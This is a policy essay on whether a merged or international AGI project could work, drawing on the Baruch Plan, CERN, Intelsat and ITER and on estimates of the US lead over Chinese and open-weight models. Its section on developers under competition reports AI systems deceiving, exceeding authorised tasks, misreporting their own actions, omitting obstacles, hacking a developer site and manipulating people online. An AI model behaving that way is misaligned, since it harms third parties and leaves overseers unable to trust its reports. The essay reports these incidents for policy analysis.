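In January 1946 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee on international control of atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its consultants included Oppenheimer and were led by David Lilienthal, the former head of a public power company. They delivered their plan in March. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out that plan and became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

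The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, do all the mining and refining, and run every plant that could make explosive material. Countries and companies could build small research reactors and power stations under licence, using fuel the authority owned. The authority would also study atomic explosives, because only the best-informed organisation could tell which activities were dangerous.

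The consultants preferred ownership to inspection for two reasons. First, if only the authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a warning sign, and inspectors would not have to work out whether a country's mine was really for peaceful purposes. Second, they doubted that an agency that only carried out inspections could attract capable staff, whereas scientists who developed the technology would understand what they were inspecting. Both arguments also favour a global AGI project over an inspectorate for AI.

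The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among nations so that a breakdown would not leave the technology with one country. Forethought's proposal to put half of its project's datacentres outside the United States has a similar purpose. The consultants' line between safe and dangerous work depended partly on the mistaken belief that the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel, or treat it so that nobody could use it in a bomb.

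The United States would first share information, then hand over its plants, and surrender its bombs only at the end. The consultants set no date for it to stop making more. For the Soviets, this meant opening their country to foreigners while the Americans went on building bombs. The Americans risked speeding up the Soviet programme with each disclosure, and could not take the information back if the deal failed.

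### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen partly to please conservatives in Congress, presented the American plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. He had made the consultants' plan harsher and friendlier to business. He began, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with his own plan. The table draws on Zaidi and Dafoe's summaries of both plans.

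| Issue | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous nuclear work | An international authority owns or manages it; companies may mine and refine | States keep it, but may not make weapons |
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up late in the process | Destroyed within three months |
| Violators | Swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack | Punished under each country's own laws |
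| Security Council veto | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

The first step of Baruch's plan favoured the United States, which would learn what uranium and facilities the Soviet Union had and could then walk away having revealed little. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, its secrecy about its science and about its uranium. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

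The public argument was mostly about the veto. Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to block punishment of a violator. Acheson and Wallace thought this hardly mattered, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was war, which no veto could prevent. Baruch had stressed the issue so heavily in public that he had little room to compromise. In the final vote in December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission backed his plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and in 1957 governments founded the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, as *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) recounts.

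### Why the plan failed

Explanations for the Baruch Plan's failure differ on whether better terms could have saved it. A study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which Hatz reviews, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. If so, a fairer offer might have had a chance. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, which would threaten any global project, however fair.

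Zaidi and Dafoe find so many causes for the Baruch Plan's failure that removing one or two would probably not have saved it. Baruch's vanity and muddled American policymaking did harm, but many American leaders also wanted to keep the bomb so they could defend Europe with a smaller army and use it as a bargaining tool. Disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran were destroying what trust remained. After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb, which no redrafting of the plan could have changed, and Stalin opposed foreign inspectors anyway.

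If this account is right, a better-written treaty for a global AGI project would not be enough either. The United States and China would need to want the project more than they wanted to win the race to AGI, and each would have to show its rival sites that the rival might later attack. But the history is a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

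One untried approach is to negotiate control before the technology exists. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start talks on control before the bomb was finished. Churchill angrily refused. Baruch made his offer after the United States already had bombs, so agreement meant giving up a monopoly. No country has AGI yet, and leaders would find it easier to agree to share it before they had it. They may also be less frightened. The destruction of two cities helped turn a radical plan into official American policy within months, and an AGI project founded before any such disaster would have to win support without one.

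### How far the comparison holds

The Manhattan Project is now a common model for AI policy. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). She argues that writers have given too little attention to three parts of the comparison: who gives the orders, how safety works, and what the Manhattan label implies. She thinks a closer look at them shows that the US government needs room and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. That is a reason to resist the hurry the label suggests.

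Gibbons finds the comparison between ordering a nuclear launch and releasing an AI model partly useful. An American president can launch nuclear weapons alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a powerful model. Most Americans dislike the president's sole authority, some members of Congress want to limit it, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. But a nuclear launch kills directly, whereas a released model does harm later, through the many people who use it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Merging the AI companies' efforts into one project would make the two cases more alike, because one leader would make the decision that several chief executives make now.

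Ownership is a larger difference. Governments paid for and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, so Roosevelt could create a single project without taking over an industry. A government that wanted a single AGI project would have to buy, hire or coerce companies that already lead the field and could lose customers by joining. Even in 1946, when the nuclear industry barely existed, Baruch weakened the proposed international authority by leaving mining and refining to private business.

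The use of advanced chips by ordinary businesses around the world also undermines the consultants' best argument for ownership. Uranium had few civilian uses in 1946, so the proposed authority could have treated any unapproved mine as a warning. A project that owned all advanced chips would control much of the economy. If it left them in private hands, it would have to find out what each large datacentre was doing, and the consultants had hoped to avoid that kind of inspection. A limit on the size of training runs would restore some of the advantage, since a very large unapproved run would be suspicious in itself.

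AGI would also be easier to copy than the bomb. Soviet spies could steal designs, but the Soviet Union still had to build plants to make plutonium, whereas a thief who copies model weights needs only enough computers to run them. An AGI monopoly would therefore probably be shorter than the four-year American nuclear monopoly, unless the project kept its weights far more secure than Groves kept his secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that once a country can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little and the race can slow down. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being an advantage.

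Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that much of its value does not depend on close similarity. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself, and the plans of 1946 show that governments can seriously consider ideas that would seem absurd in calmer times. Defenders can argue more directly from the supply chain. Like uranium, advanced chips are physical goods that a frontier project needs, and far fewer countries can make them than can use them. A coalition could therefore withhold them, as MAGIC and Forethought's project would. The comparison also applies to motives. Groves pressed on after Germany's defeat because of his reputation, the work already done and a new enemy to stay ahead of. These reasons had little to do with physics, and the head of an AGI project could easily have all of them.

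## What CERN, Intelsat and other shared organisations show

Governments never created the authority that Baruch proposed, but they have founded shared organisations for civilian science and technology. Three of these are useful to compare because they differ in how much a country could gain by going ahead alone. CERN runs particle accelerators near Geneva, Intelsat built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, and ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France.

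| | CERN | Intelsat | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Basic physics | Telephone and television links | A test of fusion power |
| Who paid | Members, by national income | Members, through investment and charges for use | The EU almost half, six others in equal shares |
| Founding agreement | In force 1954 | Signed 1964 | In force 2007 |
| Members' rival programmes | Allowed | Restricted until the 1970s | Allowed |
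| Outcome | Still running | Privatised in 2001 | Still under construction |

### Why CERN's members had little reason to leave

CERN took about five years to found. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reprints the early documents, beginning with a message the physicist Louis de Broglie sent to a conference in Lausanne in 1949. European governments set up a planning council in February 1952 and in July 1953 agreed on a convention that came into force in September 1954. The twelve states at the founding conference, listed on the Dutch government website Overheid.nl, included neutral Sweden and Switzerland and communist Yugoslavia, but not the United States or the Soviet Union.

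CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the organisation to "pure scientific and fundamental" research and closely related work. CERN may not do military work and must publish its results or make them generally available. Under the convention as amended in 1971, members pay in proportion to their average national income over three years, though the governing council can cap any member's share. Each state has one vote however much it pays, but loses it if it falls about two years behind on its contributions. Approving the budget takes a two-thirds majority of the states voting, and admitting a new member takes unanimity.

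Large countries could accept equal votes at CERN because the votes had little effect on their wealth or security. Members voted on which accelerators to build and how to pay for them. A member could also decline to join some programmes, and after the convention's first seven years it could leave with about a year's notice.

A CERN member had little to gain by leaving to get ahead of the others. Discoveries about high-energy particles had no obvious buyers, and CERN published its results, so a country that left would still learn of them but would lose its say over the accelerators. A country could also compete without leaving. CERN's convention calls for it to cooperate with its members' national laboratories and avoid duplicating their work, but doesn't require members to close those laboratories.

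Unlike a lead in particle physics, a lead in AGI is worth a great deal of money and perhaps military power, and publishing the methods would help those who stayed out of the project catch up. CERN is therefore weak evidence that competing AI developers would merge. It is a better precedent for a research pool devoted to safety, whose members would mostly benefit if everyone used the results.

### Intelsat under American control

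Whoever led in satellites stood to gain much more. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells Intelsat's history to support its proposal to copy the organisation. In 1960 AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, told the American regulator that it planned a global satellite system. The government wanted a quick victory in the space race. It also wanted to reach developing countries to keep them from becoming communist, and it feared that AT&T would serve only rich ones.

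In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three of its fifteen directors appointed by the president, to set up a global satellite system with other nations. The United States negotiated only with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. It avoided the United Nations because it feared Soviet delay and expected developing countries to demand one vote per state. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. The parties signed an interim agreement in August 1964.

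Votes in Intelsat depended on use of the system, which the parties estimated from telephone traffic. Counting long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, inflated the American share. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1 percent. Newcomers could together receive at most 17 percent of the votes, which would shrink the founders' shares in proportion, but the United States would always keep at least 50.5 percent. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because reducing 60.1 percent by 17 percent leaves 49.9 percent. An initial share of about 61 percent would match the other figures.

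At Intelsat, fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia together held only 8.5 points, so the United States needed some European support. But if members had not agreed within 60 days on certain matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra votes needed fell to 8.5 points. The United States could then go ahead with those three countries even if all of Europe objected. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

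Besides votes, the allies received a return on their investment, free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and a share of the contracts if their companies could match others on price and quality. COMSAT managed the system and hired companies to build the satellites, much as the AGI project modelled on Intelsat would hire AI developers. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the network reached every continent in 1969, eight years after President Kennedy committed the United States to building it.

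Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant state will sometimes accept shared ownership on terms that keep it dominant. The United States could have built the system alone, and no ally had forced it to share. COMSAT had raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before the allies signed.

Sharing Intelsat served American purposes directly. A network imposed on other countries would have won little goodwill, and it would still have needed ground stations on their territory and radio frequencies allocated by an international body in which each state had one vote. An AGI project would instead need foreign chips and chipmaking machines, which Forethought thinks give allies more bargaining power than they had over satellites. That power could also slow negotiations, and it would shrink once the United States had enough chips or could make its own.

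Intelsat's history also bears on whether a merged project would give up speed for some public benefit. AT&T favoured satellites in medium orbits, and letting it build them would probably have been the fastest way to an international network. The US government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, because they could serve poor countries with cheaper ground stations and were more useful to the armed forces. Intelsat adopted the geostationary design. The government did give up speed, but for influence and military convenience, and it knew that Soviet satellite technology was behind. An AGI project would have to give up speed for safety, possibly with a rival only a few months behind.

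### How the satellite monopoly ended

Intelsat's interim agreement did not allow members to build separate regional systems. In 1965 a presidential security memorandum also prohibited US launches of communications satellites that were not part of Intelsat. Europe had no rocket of its own that could put communications satellites into geostationary orbit until Ariane in 1979, so the ban left European countries with little ability to compete. A coalition that withheld advanced chips from its rivals would similarly rely on controlling a scarce input.

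The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, though it was meant to be open to all states. Most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic, and the country launched its own communications satellite in 1965. It proposed a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1968 and set it up in 1971. Intersputnik remained tiny, but that is weak evidence of how states excluded from an AGI project would respond. The Soviet Union had only a modest interest in selling international telephone links, while a state that expects AGI to decide the balance of power would have strong reason to build its own.

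Intelsat's terms became less favourable to the United States in February 1973, when definitive agreements, under negotiation since 1969, replaced the interim one. They capped the American vote at 40 percent however much the country used the system, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. They also created an assembly with one vote per country, though a board whose members were chosen by their shares ran daily business. Members could now set up separate systems if they followed a procedure.

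American negotiators had expected their position to weaken, but they accepted a later renegotiation in exchange for a quick deal and control over the early decisions. The Europeans agreed because they expected their technology to catch up. Forethought has copied this arrangement in its draft AGI treaty, under which members would agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This timing is risky for the allies because, if AGI made the United States far stronger, they would be renegotiating when it needed them least. Forethought accepts that growing American dominance could make the trade less attractive to the United States.

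Intelsat kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for more than a decade. If an AGI project kept its monopoly as long, the project would have ample time for the 69-month slowdown in Gan's model. But Intelsat's members ended its monopoly once they had reasons to compete. Several European countries formed Eutelsat, which began regional service in the early 1980s, and President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984. Much of the telephone traffic then moved to fibre-optic cables. After the Cold War, the United States also had less use for a network designed to win over poor countries, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

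### Delay and cost at ITER

ITER's seven members are the EU, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They include most of the countries a global AGI project would need. Their reactor is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, which would help show that fusion is a practical source of energy.

The ITER fusion project is very late. The table combines dates from ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) with the project's end date and the EU's costs from the European Court of Auditors, the EU's financial watchdog. Plasma is the hot gas in which fusion happens, and deuterium and tritium are the forms of hydrogen that will fuel the reactor at full power.

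| | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation with plasma | 2025 | 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Deuterium-tritium fuel | 2035 | 2039 |
| End of project | 2042 | 2059 |
| Cost of the EU's contribution (2024 prices) | €21.6 billion | €25.8 billion |

The 2016 plan had already delayed ITER. By 2018 the project was 15 years late, according to Research Professional News' *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors' concerns* (2018). Agence Europe's *ITER nuclear fusion project could suffer further delays and cost overruns* puts the EU's construction bill at the time at €12 billion in 2008 prices, €5.4 billion more than governments had approved in 2010. The latest increase is on top of that.

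The nine-year slip in ITER's first operation somewhat exaggerates the recent delay. The old plan was for a brief, low-energy test in 2025 with important parts missing, while the new plan starts with a more complete machine. Later milestones slip by only three or four years. ITER blames the pandemic, faulty components, optimistic planning and the difficulty of building such a machine for the first time. A project run by one country could have had all these problems, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the delay came from sharing the work between countries.

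Some of ITER's delay was for safety and quality. In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly over concerns about radiation shielding, as Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports. According to Nuclear Engineering International, managers gave up the 2025 date because keeping it would have meant running a machine with known defects. The new plan adds magnet tests and replaces beryllium with tungsten in the reactor's inner wall, a change that the auditors say improves safety. So an outside regulator can stop a shared project, and its managers can put repairs ahead of a deadline. But ITER's managers did so when the deadline was already out of reach and no member expected to lose a war or an industry by waiting.

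An AGI project would lose its lead if it slipped by a year and its nearest rival were nine months behind. Its members would also have to keep paying for the work. The auditors note that ITER's council has used the 2024 plan as a working schedule without formally approving it. ITER's founding agreement expires in 2042. The council can extend it by ten years, but it would still expire seven years before the project's planned end.

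ITER was short of money again in 2026. ITER (2026) reported that all seven members had pledged continued support at their June council meeting. The council also ordered staff cuts at that meeting, according to Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), a protest from a group representing EU staff. The group quotes a message in which ITER's director-general told employees to expect a shortfall of about €170 million a year, a fifth of the organisation's income. Managers planned to cut 6 to 8 percent of posts and postpone work on about twenty systems. Construction was going better. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that in July workers installed the sixth of the reactor chamber's nine sections almost six months early.

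EuroHPC, the European supercomputing programme set up in only ten months, is much closer to AI and has had similar trouble collecting contributions. The auditors found that by the end of 2024, participating states had provided only 5 percent of their target for the 2021 to 2027 budget period, and private members had provided €2.8 million out of €900 million. The states' figure excludes money they pay directly to contractors, and the rules limit companies to a small part of the programme. EuroHPC had also moved resources to new AI computing centres, which delayed its other projects. Of the 39 extra posts it was supposed to fill by the end of 2023, 14 were still vacant a year later. Governments can set up a shared computing body quickly, but an AGI project would need to get chips and staff just as quickly.

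### The programmes that members kept

None of these organisations required its members to stop their own work in a field they considered decisive for security. CERN's members can withhold any information if they think sharing it would harm their security. Intelsat restricted competing commercial satellites, but national armed forces built their own classified systems. American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. ITER's members can pursue fusion at home, and in November 2026 France, the host country, announced a ten-year national fusion strategy, according to World Nuclear News' *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (2026).

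This freedom helps explain why cooperation has survived bad relations between members. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia still had a role in ITER in September 2026, despite EU sanctions over the war in Ukraine. The EU relies partly on Russian expertise and technology for the reactor, and neither side has to give up a weapon or a military lead to stay.

An AGI project could not easily make the same exception for military work. A communications satellite for the army is a separate machine from one that carries telephone calls, but a general AI system could do both military and civilian work. If members kept the right to train frontier systems for their armed forces, they would still be racing each other. Giving up that right would mean accepting the kind of restraint that the Baruch Plan required and governments refused.

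Forethought suggests limiting membership to the five English-speaking intelligence allies, or giving full technical access only to a few founders. It also hopes that AI could help members check that nobody was using the shared models for military purposes. A small club of close allies would share secrets more easily, but it would remove few rivals from the race and leave China outside.

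## How developers behave under competition and how much delay a lead buys

With each new model, AI companies have to choose between safety and keeping pace with rivals, a choice that CERN, Intelsat and ITER seldom faced. The case for merging the companies depends on the premise that competition makes them choose badly. Several of their employees said in 2026 that it does, but Anthropic and OpenAI also took precautions that put them at some disadvantage while they were competing.

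### Warnings from staff

Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon argued their safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that colleagues who saw the hazards carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

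Joe Benton writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that every frontier company underinvests in safety because falling behind is too damaging. He notes that hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet. He thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

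That month Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. If staff at AI companies reason the same way, they may sincerely underrate the danger. Bengio had told the UN Security Council in September that the companies admit to catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

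Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, disputes some commentators' suspicion that AI companies issue such warnings to raise their share prices or win favourable regulation. He argues that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it does not show that competition makes companies disregard it.

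The former employees saw how their companies make decisions, and they gave up their jobs. But they are self-selected, since people who think their company is careful enough have less reason to resign. The incidents Benton describes may have happened because the companies skipped precautions to save time, or because nobody yet knows how to control such agents, in which case a monopolist would have had similar accidents. Anthropic's policy change is more direct evidence, because the company replaced a promise to pause with rules that take account of what its rivals do.

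### Precautions in the middle of the race

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch on 28 September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model did worse than its predecessor at staying within an authorised task and at reporting its own actions, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026).

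So a leading company will sometimes give up a major launch for safety, but in this case OpenAI lost little by doing so. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that its existing model, GPT-6 Astra, was still tied for first place on the research group Epoch AI's capability index in late October. A replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to give up the launch, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is a bad product. A harder test would be whether a company holds back a model that customers love and only its safety team fears, when a rival is about to launch.

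Both companies also gave outside assessors access. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of employees. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can publish their findings, but the companies can remove confidential material.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Competition therefore left the public unable to fully check the report's conclusions. A national project would have no domestic rivals to hide such evidence from, though it would still have foreign ones.

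### What a monopolist would have done

None of these cases shows how a developer without rivals would behave, because every leading company has competitors. As a monopolist, OpenAI might still have cancelled Astra, or it might have tested the model for longer and found the problem before planning a launch. It might also have released the model anyway, because unhappy customers would have had nowhere else to go. Public alarm was also growing when OpenAI cancelled the launch, about three weeks after Coxon resigned.

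The staff warnings have the same weakness. The Manhattan Project's scientists in Chicago protested even after Germany had surrendered, and staff at an AGI monopoly might complain as loudly about a president's deadline as they would about pressure from competitors.

Better evidence could come from following one company over time. If competition causes haste, the company should test its models for longer when it is well ahead than when a rival is close. But a company makes only a few major releases a year, and its models keep getting more capable, which is another reason to test them longer. The evidence available in 2026 makes it likely that competition reduces safety work, but gives little idea of how much.

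### How rivals can make each other safer

The size of the effect matters because competition also benefits safety. Companies publish safety research and build safer products to win customers, and, as Forethought points out, they also have an incentive to scrutinise one another's systems. Engineers at one company have the skill to find flaws in a rival's model and a commercial reason to publicise them.

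These pressures work best on faults that buyers notice, like those OpenAI found in Astra. They are weaker when the harm falls on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face, or when a model behaves well only during tests. Competitors can examine a rival's released models but not the ones it keeps for internal use. Companies also have a reason to withhold safety findings that would help others build stronger AI, as Anthropic's redactions show. Forethought is unsure whether competition does more good or harm overall, but it thinks governments could feasibly regulate the harmful effects without a merger.

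A merger could also leave everyone relying on one approach to safety. Suppose three companies each try a different method, and each method has an independent 30 percent chance of working in time. The chance that at least one works is 66 percent, compared with 30 percent for a single project that backs one method. This advantage depends on the companies sharing whatever works. If they did not share, and one uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, all three methods would have to work, and the chance of that is under 3 percent.

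The companies' methods are also less independent than the example assumes, since researchers read the same papers and move between employers. A single project could pay for several teams with different methods and make them share their results. But the same managers would decide which teams to keep, so one bad judgement could end a promising line of work everywhere. Forethought expects that having fewer projects would lead to less innovation.

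Rival companies may be harder to replace as critics, though outside assessors could fill part of the gap. In a separate review in November, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Assessors need people who understand frontier systems, however. Benton is moving from Anthropic to METR, but a secret project could prevent such moves if it restricted its staff's later jobs, as MAGIC would.

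### How far behind the rivals are

The American companies have almost no lead over each other. In late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were level at the top of Epoch AI's index, and Mantell and Stewart report that Google's best model was the closest to the top it had been since February. If one of the three paused alone, the others would probably pass it with their next releases.

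The lead over China is longer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts it at around seven months, citing a 2026 estimate. The gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is another measure, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

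Raschka (2026) gives the most recent measurement in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. He takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

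Estimates of how far open-weight models lag depend on the test. Mantell and Stewart put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Private benchmarks are probably a better guide to real ability, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. An estimate of three months may therefore be too low.

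Other measurements compare scores instead of dates. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the gap at 6 percent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3 percent in October. These figures suggest that the American lead is shrinking, but they can't be converted into months. In Raschka's data, Kimi scores 8 percent below the leading closed model and is three months behind, but on another test the same percentage could mean a different delay.

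All these comparisons use publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. A national project's lead would be the gap between the best unreleased systems on each side, which outsiders cannot measure.

### What the lead is worth

A lead in months can be converted into capability using *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model succeeds at it half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A lead of *L* months is therefore *L*/3.6 doublings, which makes the leader's time horizon 2^(*L*/3.6) times the follower's. The table uses the midpoint where a source gives a range.

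| Gap | Months | Doublings | Leader's time horizon, as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed over open models, private tests | 9 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| United States over China | 7 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Closed over open models, cybersecurity | 6.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Closed models over Amazon's Ergo | 5.8 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Closed over open models, 2026 average | 4 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Closed models over Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

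A seven-month lead is thus about two doublings, and a three-month lead is less than one. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. On this trend, a rival seven months behind could complete tasks of about 7 hours, and one three months behind could complete tasks of about 15 hours.

If the leader stops and the rival keeps its usual pace, the rival catches up after seven months in one case and three in the other. An American project could pause for no longer than that without losing its lead, because merging the American companies would not slow the Chinese ones. Pooling the American companies' chips might lengthen the lead, but the project would have to build up that extra lead before it could use it to pause.

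The limit applies to all the project's pauses together. If the project stops for one month of testing each time its time horizon doubles, it loses one month of lead per doubling. A seven-month lead would then last for seven doublings, or about 32 months, and a three-month lead would last for three, or about 14 months. If the trend continued from 27 hours, seven doublings would produce systems that could do tasks of about 3,500 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work. Three doublings would reach only 216 hours, a little over five weeks. With the shorter lead, the project could run out of time for testing before it built the systems that most needed it.

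The pace of progress may also change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI's help with the research. If a rival's pace doubled during the pause, it would close a seven-month gap in three and a half months. If only the leader had sped up before the pause, the rival might need fourteen months. In Raschka's history, several leading open-weight models since 2024 have launched two to six months behind, so followers seem to have sped up along with the leaders, which makes the second case less likely.

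Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that METR's trend describes real work. At an 80 percent success rate, extrapolating the trend gives time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI reports for tasks inside the company and 41 times as long as Google reports for its own. OpenAI's reported horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. If doublings take longer in practice, a seven-month lead amounts to fewer than two doublings. The project could still pause for seven months, but it would give up less capability.

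Some proposals need far more time than any of these leads would give. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and Gan's coordinated laboratories take 51 months longer than his racing ones. An American project could take that much extra time without being overtaken only if China also slowed down or fell much further behind.

### Safety work that fits into a short pause

In three months a project could test a finished system, let outside assessors examine it, and retrain it to correct faults that the tests can measure. OpenAI's replacement for the cancelled Astra model suggests that such a repair may be only partial. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Seven months might be enough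 to retrain a system from an earlier stage and repeat all the tests.

AI could speed up the parts of this work that a computer can check, but it is less help in deciding what to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet automate its jobs. Testing whether a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching would therefore still depend heavily on human judgement. To save time, a project could design its tests and agree on its thresholds in advance, then use the pause only for work that requires the finished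 system.

Aligning superintelligence is much less predictable. Hubinger says that Anthropic is not clearly on track to solve it, and nobody can schedule the discoveries it may need. A pause of three or seven months would be enough only if researchers were already close to a solution.

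## How rivals outside the project would respond

A seven-month lead allows a seven-month pause only if the nearest rival carries on as before. A government that watched the American companies merge might speed up its own work, steal the project's work, attack the project, or ask to join it. China's response matters most, because no other country outside the United States has developers so close to the frontier.

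### China's means and intentions

China can already build AI systems that are only months behind the best American ones. American export controls restrict its access to the most capable chips, which may slow its progress and make it hard for China to overtake a merged American project. But Chinese developers have stayed close behind the leading companies despite the controls, which suggests that a follower can make up for some missing hardware by imitating the leader and writing better software.

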